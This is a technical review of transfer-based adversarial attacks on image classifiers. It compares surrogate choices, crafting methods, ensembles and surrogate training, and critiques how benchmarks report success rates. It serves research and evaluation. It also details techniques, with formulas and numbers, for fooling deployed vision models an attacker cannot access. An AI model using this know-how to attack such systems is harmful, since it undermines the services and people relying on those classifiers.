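Huan and colleagues tested this on four architectures, each fine-tuned on three datasets: CIFAR-10, photographs of 101 kinds of object, and an insurer's private pictures of cosmetics and allergic skin. The perturbation budget was 10 on the 0–255 scale. The attack changed the label of 25.9% of images on average when the attacker used the same public network that the owner had started from, and 15.0% when the attacker used a public network with a different architecture.

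The paper calls these rates "alarmingly significant", which seems too strong for the second one. The targets already misclassified between 8% and 15% of the unaltered images, 11.6% on average. The paper defines the attack's rate as the share of labels that changed, not the share that were wrong, so it should not be comparable to these error rates. However, the
count seems to include images the target got wrong anyway, because plain FGSM, which had almost no effect in this setting, scored only 0.4 to 2.5 points above each target's ordinary error rate. If so, the attack across architectures added only three or four points.

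Much of the better result with the matching public network comes from shared weights. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of sharing weights on MNIST and USPS digits. At the largest budget, the target's accuracy stayed above 80% when its owner had trained it independently. Accuracy was 70.6% when attacker and owner had both fine-tuned the same third network, which had been trained on photographs of house numbers, and 17.5% when the owner had fine-tuned the attacker's own network. In that last case, the transferred examples did more damage than FGSM computed on the target itself.

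## Which surrogates and crafting methods transfer best?

An attacker may have little choice about the training data, but can choose the surrogate and the method for crafting adversarial examples on it. With a poor choice, most of the examples fool only the surrogate, as happened with I-FGSM in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (Ma, Farahmand and colleagues, 2023) compares this to overfitting in ordinary training. The change to the image corresponds to a model's parameters, the surrogate to the training data, and the target to the test data. Taking many steps on one surrogate is like training a model for a long time on a single example. The attacker climbs the surrogate's loss surface and may end up on a narrow peak that the target's surface doesn't have.

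Researchers have proposed dozens of remedies for poor transfer, but mostly compared them with different rival methods. Wang and colleagues tested them all on the same photographs with the same perturbation budget of 16/255, usually with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They attacked five defended targets and seven undefended ones. The undefended targets were three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

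### Momentum, neighbours and flat peaks

With m for the running total of the surrogate's gradients, each step of the momentum attack (MI-FGSM) is

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + ∇ₓL′(x̃ₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL′(x̃ₜ, y)‖₁

x̃ₜ₊₁ = Clip{ x̃ₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁) }

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of its entries' absolute values, gives every step the same weight. Without this, the late steps would dominate because the gradient grows during the attack. On a ResNet-50, Ma and colleagues measured an average gradient length of 0.056 on ordinary photographs and 0.453 on photographs altered with PGD.

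Suppose one pixel's entry in the scaled gradient is 0.3, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.1 over four steps. I-FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, so it moves the pixel up, down, up and down, back to where it started. The momentum attack uses the sign of a running total, which with μ = 1 is 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, so it moves the pixel up every time. Momentum raised the success rate from 36.5% to 57.9% on VGG-16 and from 7.5% to 14.5% on the plain vision transformer, ViT. The momentum attack needs no more gradient computations than I-FGSM.

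Momentum averages gradients over time. An attacker can also average them over space, since the gradient at one exact point may reflect a small bump that only the surrogate has. Variance tuning does this by adding a correction V to the gradient at the current image:

V = E[∇ₓL′(x′, y)] − ∇ₓL′(x̃ₜ, y)

where x′ is a random point near x̃ₜ. Adding V to the gradient cancels the second term, so the attacker ends up following the average gradient of the neighbourhood. Combined with momentum, this method (VMI-FGSM) fooled VGG-16 on 70.8% of the images and ViT on 31.9%.

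Other attacks look for a broad peak instead of a high one. If the target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly displaced, an adversarial example on a narrow peak may lie in a valley of the target's surface, while one on a broad plateau probably still has a high loss. Reverse adversarial perturbation, or RAP, expresses this as a contest between the attacker's change and a small disturbance n that works against it:

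max over x̃ of min over n of L′(x̃ + n, y), with ‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and ‖n‖∞ ≤ εₙ

Some attacks seek flatness, meaning that the loss stays high at every point near the adversarial example. RAP, one such attack, reached 87.8% on VGG-16 but only 23.8% on ViT. Two newer attacks did much better on ViT. PGN, which penalises large gradients near the adversarial example, reached 50.1%, and MEF, which samples the worst points in the neighbourhood, reached 68.4%. This doesn't prove that flatness causes transfer, because these attacks also use many gradients per step, and averaging alone helps.

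### Varying the image

Instead of nearby points, the attacker can compute the gradient on altered versions of the whole picture. With T₁ to T_N as random transformations, the attack follows

g = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL′(Tᵢ(x̃), y)

Resizing a photograph before classifying it is equivalent to using a different classifier whose first layer does the resizing. An attacker who averages the loss over many transformations is therefore in effect attacking many related models while training only one. A change that works only when the object is in one exact position will not raise the average loss much.

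The earliest of these methods, diverse inputs (DIM), randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size. It fooled VGG-16 on 71.0% of the images and ViT on 27.5%. Wang and colleagues find that transforming parts of the image separately works better than transforming the whole. Block shuffle and rotation (BSR), which cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them, fooled VGG-16 on 96.8% of the images and ViT on 54.3%. DeCoWA, which warps the image elastically, fooled VGG-16 more often (98.7%) than it fooled the surrogate (92.6%).

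The most successful attack in the benchmark is OPS, which combines many transformations with random disturbances of the adversarial example. It fooled VGG-16 on 98.8% of the images and ViT on 90.6%.

### Features and gradients inside the surrogate

The surrogate's output layer may be the wrong thing to attack, because it depends on the surrogate's own way of combining features. A feature attack instead disturbs an intermediate layer, whose features other networks are more likely to share. Write φⱼ for the j-th feature in such a layer. The feature importance-aware attack, FIA, minimises

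Σⱼ wⱼ · φⱼ(x̃)

where wⱼ is the average derivative of the surrogate's output with respect to that feature, computed over copies of the image with random parts masked. A feature that supports the true label in most of the copies gets a large positive weight, so the attack suppresses it. Masking plays the same role as the transformations above, since features that matter in only one version of the picture get less weight.

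FIA did better than plain momentum on VGG-16 (71.2% against 57.9%) but worse on ViT (12.6% against 14.5%). Its successor, BFA, tries to separate features that matter only to the surrogate from features that other models probably use too, and reached 94.1% on VGG-16 and 52.7% on ViT. Li and colleagues, who had measured how the gradients of surrogate and target diverge, used their findings to design an attack that mixes the features of the adversarial example with those of the original image while computing the gradient. It reached 87.4% on VGG-16 and 44.6% on ViT.

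Attackers can also leave the surrogate's output unchanged and alter only the way they compute its gradient. In a ResNet, each block adds its result to its own input:

zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + Fᵢ(zᵢ)

A residual block outputs zᵢ + Fᵢ(zᵢ), so its exact derivative is 1 + Fᵢ′(zᵢ). The skip gradient method multiplies the second term by a number γ below 1, so a larger share of the gradient flows through the direct connection.

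A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and outputs 0 for negative ones. A unit that outputs 0 is inactive and normally blocks the gradient, but linear backpropagation (LinBP) lets the gradient through. BPA replaces the ReLU's on-off derivative with a smooth one and makes a similar change to max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values. Li and colleagues had found that the pattern of active units was one of two causes of poor alignment between models, which may explain why it helps to make the gradient depend less on that pattern.

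An attacker with many images can also train a generator, a network that produces the change to an image in one pass. The best generator in the benchmark, LTP, learned to push a classifier's features away from their original values and reached 99.8% on VGG-16 and 53.5% on ViT.

### Comparing the methods

The averages in this table cover the seven undefended networks other than the surrogate.

| Attack | Remedy | VGG-16 | ViT | Average |
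|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | None | 36.5% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | Average over neighbours | 70.8% | 31.9% | 54.6% |
| PGN | Flat peaks | 88.7% | 50.1% | 75.7% |
| MEF | Flat peaks | 95.3% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| DIM | Resizing and padding | 71.0% | 27.5% | 50.9% |
| BSR | Shuffled and rotated blocks | 96.8% | 54.3% | 84.5% |
| OPS | Many transformations and disturbances | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.5% |
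| FIA | Intermediate features | 71.2% | 12.6% | 39.4% |
| BFA | Intermediate features | 94.1% | 52.7% | 80.7% |
| Skip gradient method | Altered gradients | 73.2% | 18.9% | 47.2% |
| LinBP | Altered gradients | 87.7% | 18.9% | 48.5% |
| BPA | Altered gradients | 96.9% | 41.4% | 72.6% |

Wang and colleagues advise against ranking attacks from different families against each other, because an attacker can combine them. Most of the attacks that use transformed images, features or altered gradients already include momentum. The benchmark doesn't test further combinations.

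Newer attacks often aren't better than older ones in the same family. The benchmark lists 21 gradient-based attacks after variance tuning, roughly in order of publication, and 10 of them have a lower overall average than variance tuning. Of the 15 attacks on transformed images that follow DEM, an extension of diverse inputs, 7 do worse than DEM. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, which left out strong competing attacks or compared attacks on transformed images only with gradient-based ones.

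Even this benchmark doesn't equalise computation. All untargeted attacks take 10 steps, but one that samples 20 neighbours per step computes at least 200 gradients instead of 10. Some of the methods that appear weak use little computation, and some of the strong ones may owe part of their success to using more. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation each attack uses. The extra computation may not matter much to a non-adaptive attacker, who needs to craft each example only once.

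The ranking also changes with the conditions. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine attacks on 68 undefended ImageNet models with a budget of 4/255. The models misclassified 71.1% of images altered with Admix (which blends in a little of another picture), 68.0% with OPS and 65.7% with PGN, compared with 24.2% without an attack. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, Admix averaged only 61.1% on undefended targets, far behind OPS. The smaller budget may partly explain the difference, and so may the choice of surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues used the surrogates from each attack's original paper where available, so the attacks did not all start from the same model.

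### The surrogate's architecture

When the surrogate is a ResNet-50, convolutional targets are easier to fool than transformers. The momentum attack fooled the three convolutional networks on 37% to 58% of the images and the four transformers on 15% to 28%. Similar designs don't fully explain this, because a transformer surrogate doesn't show the opposite pattern. When the surrogate was a ViT, TGR, an attack made for transformers that reduces extreme gradients in their layers, fooled VGG-16 on 80.3% of the images and the three other transformers on 61.3% to 75.1%. VGG-16 seems to be an easy target for almost any surrogate, and ViT a hard one.

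Models from the same family are good surrogates for each other. *Defense That Attacks* reports strong transfer from small networks to larger ones in the same family, such as from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201 and from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base, even without special training. EfficientNet-B0 also worked well against unrelated targets. The paper's explanation is that EfficientNet-B0 bases its decisions on wider areas of the image than most ordinary networks do. A non-adaptive attacker usually doesn't know the target's family, so a surrogate that works against many families is more useful than one that works very well against its own.

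### Several surrogates

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can attack several architectures at once. Liu and colleagues introduced this in 2016, reasoning that a change that fools several models is more likely to fool another. As Wang and colleagues describe the method, the attacker averages the predicted probabilities of K surrogates, which gives the loss

L_ens(x, y) = −log( (1/K) · Σₖ pₖ(y | x) )

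Later attackers averaged the models' raw scores or their losses instead.

In the benchmark, the momentum attack with plain averaging over ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 fooled the four transformers on an average of 54% of the images, compared with 23% for the same attack on ResNet-50 alone. The near-perfect rates on the four convolutional networks don't count as transfer because these networks were the surrogates.

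| Ensemble attack | How it uses the surrogates | ViT | Average of four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Equal weights | 32.2% | 54% |
| AdaEA | Adjusts the weights and reduces conflicting gradients | 32.1% | 54% |
| SVRE | Corrects for differences between the gradients | 31.5% | 54% |
| SMER | Attacks the surrogates in turn and learns their weights | 33.0% | 55% |
| CWA | Looks for flat peaks that the surrogates share | 23.9% | 40% |
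| LGV | Collects versions of a network during extra training | 28.0% | 45% |
| MBA | Samples networks from a distribution over the weights | 53.7% | 71% |

In Wang and colleagues' results, plain averaging succeeded on 66.8% of the images across all 13 models, including the surrogates and the defended targets. AdaEA succeeded on 67.1%, a difference too small to matter, and SVRE, SMER and CWA did worse than plain averaging. These numbers hardly support the paper's conclusion that all four alternatives outperform plain averaging.

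MBA is the exception. It fine-tunes a surrogate once to estimate a range of plausible weights, samples several networks from that range, and attacks them together. Its success suggests that an ensemble can gain more from varying the network weights than from weighting its members cleverly. But variation alone isn't enough, since ghost networks, which create variants of a surrogate by randomly switching off units and changing skip connections, averaged only 43.9% overall.

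A better crafting method can also help more than adding surrogates. Using a single ResNet-50, MEF fooled the four transformers on 82% of the images, far more than the momentum method did with plain averaging over four surrogates.

### Training a better surrogate

Most attackers train a surrogate only for accuracy. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) treat the training as part of the attack. They start from an odd earlier finding that adversarial training makes a network a better surrogate when the perturbation budget is small, but a worse one when it is large.

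They explain this with gradient similarity and smoothness. Gradient similarity is the same cosine that Demontis and colleagues call alignment. They measure smoothness by σ, the largest curvature of the loss at an input (the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). If σ is low, a direction that works at the original image still works after several steps.

Adversarial training reduces σ. Let r be the budget for the adversarial examples in training. Besides the ordinary loss, the network then has to keep down the extra loss that the worst change within the budget can cause. If the ordinary loss is near its minimum at x, its gradient there is close to zero, and a Taylor expansion gives

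max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r of L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y) ≈ ½ · σ(x) · r²

The penalty on curvature grows with the square of the training budget. In the experiments, curvature fell steeply at small budgets and then levelled off because the models were already very smooth, but similarity to the targets' gradients kept falling. The gain in smoothness therefore outweighs the loss of similarity at small budgets, while the loss is greater at large ones.

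Zhang and colleagues suspect that similarity falls because adversarial examples look unlike natural images, and training on them shifts the surrogate's data distribution away from the target's. If so, other changes to the training data should have the same effect. They tested Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, Cutout, which masks part of an image, and label smoothing, which moves some probability from the true label to all the others. Blending or softening the labels reduced similarity a lot, while Cutout reduced it least and made no clear difference on one of the two datasets. Adversarial examples from almost every surrogate trained in these ways transferred worse than those from an ordinary one.

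Engineers use such tricks to make classifiers more accurate, so the most accurate surrogates were the worst for attacks. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that vision transformers may have a poor reputation as surrogates because of how people usually train them, not because of their design.

They then looked for training methods that increase smoothness without changing the data. One adds a penalty on the input gradient to the training loss:

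L_train = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ L(xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖₂ ]

Another, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), asks that the loss stay low when the network's weights θ change slightly:

min over θ of max over ‖θ̂ − θ‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(θ̂)

SAM smooths the loss with respect to the input less than the gradient penalty does, but it brings the surrogate's gradients closer to those of models trained in other ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined SAM with a similar penalty on the derivatives of the network's scores.

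The table shows untargeted success rates for PGD, averaged over four target architectures. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNette, which consists of ten easy ImageNet classes.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 at 4/255 | at 8/255 | at 16/255 | ImageNette at 4/255 | at 8/255 | at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 81% | 94% | 11% | 27% | 59% |
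| CutMix, at its strongest | 13% | 19% | 30% | 5% | 8% | 17% |
| Adversarial training | 57% | 87% | 97% | 17% | 58% | 97% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 60% | 95% | 100% | 23% | 68% | 96% |
| SAM | 76% | 97% | 100% | 20% | 52% | 86% |
| SAM with the score penalty | 81% | 98% | 100% | 33% | 77% | 97% |

Surrogates regularised with SAM transferred better than those regularised with an input-gradient penalty in 11 of 12 comparisons on CIFAR-10, but worse in 11 of 12 on ImageNette. The penalty produced smoother models on both datasets, so smoothness alone doesn't determine transfer. This qualifies Demontis and colleagues' finding that strongly regularised surrogates transfer better.

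Adversarially training the surrogate helped more on ImageNette than on CIFAR-10, and much more at large attack budgets than at 4/255. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, it reduced the success rate against one target, a DenseNet121, from 70.7% to 65.3%. A smooth surrogate is most useful when the attack moves far from the original image, because an ordinary surrogate's gradients become unreliable there.

#### Aligning the surrogate with a witness

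Ma and colleagues improve a finished surrogate by fine-tuning it for one epoch, a single pass over the training data, to imitate another independently trained model. They call the other model the witness. The surrogate learns to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

min over θ of the average over x of KL( surrogate's probabilities at x, witness's probabilities at x )

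The attacker can train both models on their own data, so the method requires no access to the target. It also works when the witness is smaller than the surrogate. Aligning a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 cut the average length of the ResNet-50's input gradient from 0.056 to 0.032 on ordinary photographs and from 0.453 to 0.171 on adversarial ones. The loss surface around the adversarial examples became visibly flatter in the cases Ma and colleagues plotted. The changes PGD makes to the images also became coarser, with less of the fine pixel noise that is often specific to one model.

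In Wang and colleagues' independent benchmark, the momentum attack crafted on an aligned ResNet-50 fooled the seven other undefended networks on 72.6% of the images on average, compared with 34.3% when crafted on an ordinary ResNet-50.

Label smoothing also trains the surrogate on probabilities instead of a single correct label, and also makes it smoother, yet its results were bad. It differs from this method in spreading the remaining probability evenly over all wrong labels. A witness might give a photograph of a washing machine 6% for "dryer" and almost nothing for "sled dog". The surrogate therefore learns which wrong labels another model rates as more likely. Li and colleagues traced part of the poor alignment between models to differences in these probabilities, which suggests why learning them would help.

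The strongest retraining method in the benchmark, DRA, fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradient points away from what images of the true class normally look like. Attacks crafted on this surrogate fooled ViT on 75.3% of the images and the seven undefended networks on an average of 88.2%.

#### Training for longer

LGV shows that additional training can help even without a new training objective. The attacker continues training a finished network with a high learning rate, saves several versions as the weights change, and attacks them in random order. This avoids having to train several networks from scratch. The gain may come as much from the variety of the saved networks as from the longer training. Zhang and colleagues found that applying LGV to an already good surrogate can make transfer worse.

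### The dispute over robust surrogates

*Defense That Attacks* reports that adversarially trained surrogates transfer better than ordinary ones, against both ordinary and adversarially trained targets. The experiment used four small networks as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The attack was MIG, a momentum attack that averages the gradient along a path from a black image to the photograph, with a budget of 16/255. The paper attributes the better transfer to the image features the networks rely on. On a picture of an ostrich, an ordinary DenseNet121 relied on feathers and patches of background, while the adversarially trained one relied on the head, body and legs, which other models are likely to use as well.

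Using nine attacks and 181 models, Fenaux and colleagues instead found that attacks work best when the surrogate and target are both defended or both undefended. Their defended models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. In the table, the results at 16/255 are from *Defense That Attacks*, converted from accuracy to error. The others are Fenaux and colleagues' averages over all nine attacks, shown as a range where they tried three defended surrogates.

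| Surrogate | Target | ImageNet at 16/255 | ImageNet at 4/255 | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 67.1% | 57.4% | 77.4% |
| Defended | Ordinary | 73.4% | 29.6–32.4% | 20.7–28.2% |
| Ordinary | Defended | 51.9% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Defended | Defended | 86.8% | 31.8–32.7% | 19.4–21.3% |

Across the studies, attacks on defended targets do more damage when the surrogate is also defended. The gain looks small in Fenaux and colleagues' averages, partly because those averages include attacks that barely work. VNI-FGSM, a momentum attack with variance tuning, raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models from 12.3% to 15.7% with an ordinary surrogate and to 29.5% with a defended one.

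The error rates in *Defense That Attacks* don't account for mistakes on unaltered images, and its adversarially trained networks got between 28% and 50% of those wrong. Comparing the two kinds of target is therefore risky, but comparing surrogates on the same targets is still fair.

The results conflict on ordinary targets. A defended surrogate was slightly better than an ordinary one in *Defense That Attacks* but much worse in Fenaux and colleagues' experiments. The most likely reason is that the defences differed in strength relative to the attacks. The surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* were trained against changes of 2/255, and the attack was eight times as large. The RobustBench models are built to withstand 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and Fenaux and colleagues attacked with the same budgets.

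This fits Zhang and colleagues' account, in which light adversarial training improves a surrogate and strong training worsens it, and their finding that the benefit grows with the attack budget. But the two studies also differ in other ways. *Defense That Attacks* used ready-made ordinary models and trained only the robust ones itself, so the ordinary and robust models may also differ in data augmentation, which affects transfer. Settling this would require attacking the same targets with lightly and strongly trained surrogates at several budgets.

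Results with LGV also hint that strong defences hide something an attacker could use. When Fenaux and colleagues ran LGV on their most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, ordinary targets misclassified 95.5% of the images. None of the other eight attacks exceeded 33% with the same surrogate. The researchers believe that LGV's extra training, which doesn't use adversarial examples, undoes much of the defence.

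#### Does more robustness help?

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether the more robust defended surrogates transfer better. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under a strong white-box attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten as surrogates to attack the other defended models. For the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its success was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they conclude that robustness doesn't matter much.

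This result doesn't contradict *Defense That Attacks*. It compares defended surrogates with each other, not with ordinary ones, and covers only defended targets.

It is also weaker than it sounds. With ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so a test could easily miss a real one of that size. And if transfer first rises and then falls as robustness increases, as Zhang and colleagues found for adversarial training, the rise and fall can cancel out and leave a correlation near zero.

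#### Choosing without knowing the target

A non-adaptive attacker may not know whether the target has a defence. Fenaux and colleagues' results for VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10 show what is at stake. An ordinary surrogate produced an error rate of 85.6% on undefended targets and 15.7% on defended ones, while a defended surrogate produced about 30% on either. If p is the probability that the target has no defence, the ordinary surrogate is the better bet when

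85.6p + 15.7(1 − p) > 29.8p + 29.5(1 − p)

which holds for p above about 0.20. On ImageNet at 4/255, the same calculation gives about 0.22. At these budgets, an attacker with a single surrogate should therefore use a defended one only if they are roughly 80% sure that the target is defended too.

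## How far can reported success rates be trusted?

Fenaux and colleagues attacked defended CIFAR-10 models with VNI-FGSM from an ordinary surrogate, and the models' error rate was 15.7%. The attack accounted for only about 3.4 points of that. The rest matches the models' error rate on unaltered images, so treating 15.7% as the chance that the attack works overestimates it several times over.

### Errors that the attack didn't cause

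Wang and colleagues use the same measure as Tramèr and colleagues, the share of altered images that the target labels wrongly. An image that the target already labeled wrongly before the attack counts as a success, even if the attack had no effect on it.

A reported success rate can include errors the target would have made without an attack. Suppose a target misclassifies 350 of 1,000 unaltered photographs, and 400 of the same photographs after an attack. The usual measure gives a success rate of 40%, but the unaltered photographs would have scored 35%. If all 350 stayed misclassified, the attack reversed only 50 of the target's 650 correct decisions, or 7.7%.

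Write c for the error rate on the original images, a for the error rate on the altered ones, and k for the share of initially wrong images that stay wrong. The share of correct decisions that the attack reverses is then

s = (a − k·c) / (1 − c)

The two error rates don't determine k, since an attack can accidentally push a misclassified image back to its true label. If this happened to 20 of the 350 misclassified images, the attack must have turned 70 correct classifications into errors instead of 50, and s is 10.8%. In practice k is probably close to 1, because the attack pushes images away from their true labels, but confirming this requires an image-by-image count.

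The simplest solution is to test only images that the target classifies correctly before the attack. According to Suya and colleagues, the evaluations in their survey implicitly do this. Wang and colleagues' formula doesn't require it.

A success rate corrected for errors on clean images can still overstate the attack's effectiveness, because a large change to an image may cause errors whatever its direction. To check this, a tester can raise or lower each colour value by ε at random and measure the target's error rate on the result. Any errors beyond that rate under the real attack come from the direction the surrogate supplied.

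Both problems appear in the results of *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which tested 23 transfer attacks with a budget of 16/255 and a ResNet-50 surrogate. The paper used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that four ordinary convolutional networks all classify correctly, and reported every target's accuracy on the originals. DI is the attack that Wang and colleagues call DIM, and RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate.

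| Target | Error on originals | PGD | DI | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, undefended | 0% | 79.6% | 99.0% | 77.7% |
| AT, adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget | 22.2% | 22.1% | 22.9% | 62.0% |
| FD, adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget | 18.6% | 18.6% | 19.5% | 53.4% |
| AT2, adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget | 23.0% | 61.2% | 62.3% | 87.3% |

PGD's reported success rate of 22.1% against the AT model is slightly below the model's error rate on the original photographs, so the attack did not increase the model's errors overall. RFA's success rate was 62.0%, which means it fooled the model on about half of the images the model had originally classified correctly, if the images it had originally misclassified stayed wrong.

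The results on the AT2 model show why a noise test is useful. PGD's success rate is 38 points after subtracting the clean error, and DI, which does far better than PGD on the DenseNet, is only one point ahead of it here. Perhaps any disturbance of this size makes the model misclassify images, in which case the 38 points are not evidence of transfer. Zhao and colleagues attribute AT2's weakness to its training with a different norm, which fits this reading, but they report no results for random noise.

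Some measures of success don't use the true label. Zhao and colleagues also tested a commercial service that has its own set of labels, and counted any change in its top label as a success. The error on the original inputs is then zero by definition, but a switch between two equally good labels also counts as a success.

### The benchmark's 40%

Dozens of attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark have success rates between 38% and 42% against its adversarially trained model. They include attacks that rarely succeed against other models and attacks that almost always succeed against undefended ones.

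| Attack | VGG-16, undefended | Adversarially trained model | Points above the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | 89.4% | 38.4% | 0 |
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 39.7% | 1.3 |
| FGSM | 54.6% | 40.0% | 1.6 |
| LTP | 99.8% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| MEF | 95.3% | 47.6% | 9.2 |
| OPS | 98.8% | 60.9% | 22.5 |
| DRA | 96.8% | 70.8% | 32.4 |

The defended model probably misclassifies nearly 40% of the photographs even without an attack, which would explain why I-FGSM's reported success rate is higher against it than against the undefended VGG-16. The benchmark's tables have no row for unaltered images, so they can't confirm this. Zhao and colleagues' 22.2% can't be used instead, because they had excluded photographs that are difficult for ordinary networks, and their defended model may be a different one. However, an error rate near 40% would not be unusual, since it is within the range for the adversarially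 trained networks in *Defense That Attacks*.

The lowest score, 38.4%, can roughly stand in for the missing number. On that assumption, only about 1 of I-FGSM's 40 points came from the attack itself, compared with more than a third of OPS's score and nearly half of DRA's. The stand-in may be somewhat too high if even the weakest attack causes a few errors, or slightly too low if that attack corrects some. Either way, differences of a point or so between weak attacks mean little. FGSM's lead over I-FGSM on this model is three images out of 1,000.

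#### Targeted attacks and one strange row

Ordinary errors hardly inflate the success rate of a targeted attack, because a model that misclassifies a photograph will rarely choose the attacker's label out of a thousand. In Wang and colleagues' targeted tests against the adversarially trained model, every attack except OPS produced the chosen label on at most 0.3% of the images. This supports the view that the weak attacks' 40% success rate comes mostly from ordinary errors, though targeted attacks are also harder.

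Against undefended models, the targeted rates vary widely. The SU attack, which optimises a photograph together with a random crop of it, produced the chosen label for every image on the ResNet-50 surrogate but for only 6.2% of images on VGG-16. L2T, which learns which image transformations to apply at each step, reached 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT. An attack that simply averaged four convolutional surrogates never produced the chosen label on ViT. All the targeted attacks had 300 steps, compared with 10 for the untargeted ones.

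The exception is OPS, with a listed targeted success rate of 45.2% against the adversarially trained model.

| Target | OPS | Highest rate of any other targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, undefended | 19.7% | 98.4% |
| ViT, undefended | 13.0% | 41.5% |
| Adversarially trained model | 45.2% | 0.3% |
| RS, a defence based on random noise | 36.3% | 0.4% |
| DiffPure, which tries to remove the change | 39.1% | 2.9% |

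It would be surprising if an attack steered defended models to a chosen label two or three times as often as undefended ones. The row also contradicts the paper's summary, in which all attacks in this group have limited effectiveness against defences. The tests on defended models may have counted any wrong label as a success. The 45.2% rate would then be only a few points above that of the weakest untargeted attacks. Nothing in the paper confirms this, but until someone repeats the test, the row is poor evidence that targeted attacks can defeat adversarial training.

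Two other summaries also fit the table badly. Wang and colleagues write that attacks designed for targeted use generally outperform adapted untargeted ones, and that the Everywhere attack, which plants the target in many regions of the image, is the best method across nearly all models. But L2T, an adapted untargeted attack, averages 56.6% across all the models, compared with 41.3% for Everywhere. Three of the four attacks designed for targeted use average less than 22%, while four of the five adapted ones average more than 23%.

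### How large the change really is

A success rate measured at a perturbation budget of 16/255 is a poor guide to how often an attacker limited to 4/255 will succeed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNette, PGD on an ordinary surrogate succeeded more than five times as often at the larger budget.

Even at the same budget, some attacks change the image more than others, because ε caps only the largest change to any pixel. Zhao and colleagues measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which converts to a typical change per colour value:

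typical change = 255 · 10^(−PSNR/20)

PGD's average PSNR of 28.1 corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 10 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The typical change is nearly 15 for the momentum attack and almost the full budget of 16 for CDA, which uses a trained generator. Momentum raised the success rate against the DenseNet from 79.6% to 85.7%, but part of this gain may come from using more of the budget. DI reached 99.0% with practically the same typical change as PGD, so its advantage is easier to credit to the method.

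Attacks that use trained generators had some of the highest success rates, but ten graduate students who compared 3,000 pairs of adversarial images for Zhao and colleagues judged the images from these attacks to have the lowest quality. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) had already criticised how others assessed transfer and added a measure of visual similarity to its own tests.

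### Why rankings change between studies

Researchers often give a new attack of their own more computation than the older attacks they compare it with. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, variance tuning with 20 copies of the image per step fooled a ResNet-50 on 68.6% of the images, compared with 65.4% for DI with a single copy. When DI also had 20 copies, its success rate rose to 76.5%. DI is the oldest of the five attacks of this kind they compared.

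This probably helps to explain why two studies rank Admix and DI differently. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, Admix fooled VGG-16 more often than DI did (79.9% against 71.0%). Admix normally uses several copies and DI uses one. When Zhao and colleagues used five copies for every attack, DI did better (99.1% against 83.5% for Admix). The benchmark also ran these attacks for only 10 steps, while Zhao and colleagues ran them for 50.

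Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks peak within 10 steps and can then get worse, while most other iterative attacks continue to improve. Any fixed number of steps therefore favours some attacks, and Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps. Suya and colleagues prefer to give every attack the same running time, because an attacker cares about the success achievable in the time available.

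Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, using a benchmark called TA-Bench. It covers more than 30 attack methods and ten networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, with each network used in turn as the surrogate. For three methods, including variance tuning, they built a simple alternative that used the same kind of image changes and the same number of gradient computations, and the alternative did better in all three cases. The benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over varied images rather than from the mechanism each paper proposed.

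Another comparison tests whether a method still helps an attacker who already uses other good techniques. The stronger baseline combines noise, resizing, shifting, random removal of parts of the perturbation, and a form of momentum, but computes only one gradient per step. The table shows the average accuracy of nine target models on attacks made with a ResNet-50 surrogate at 8/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

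| Added method | With plain I-FGSM | With the combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 35.7% |
| RFA (adversarially trained surrogate) | 47.5% | 43.0% |
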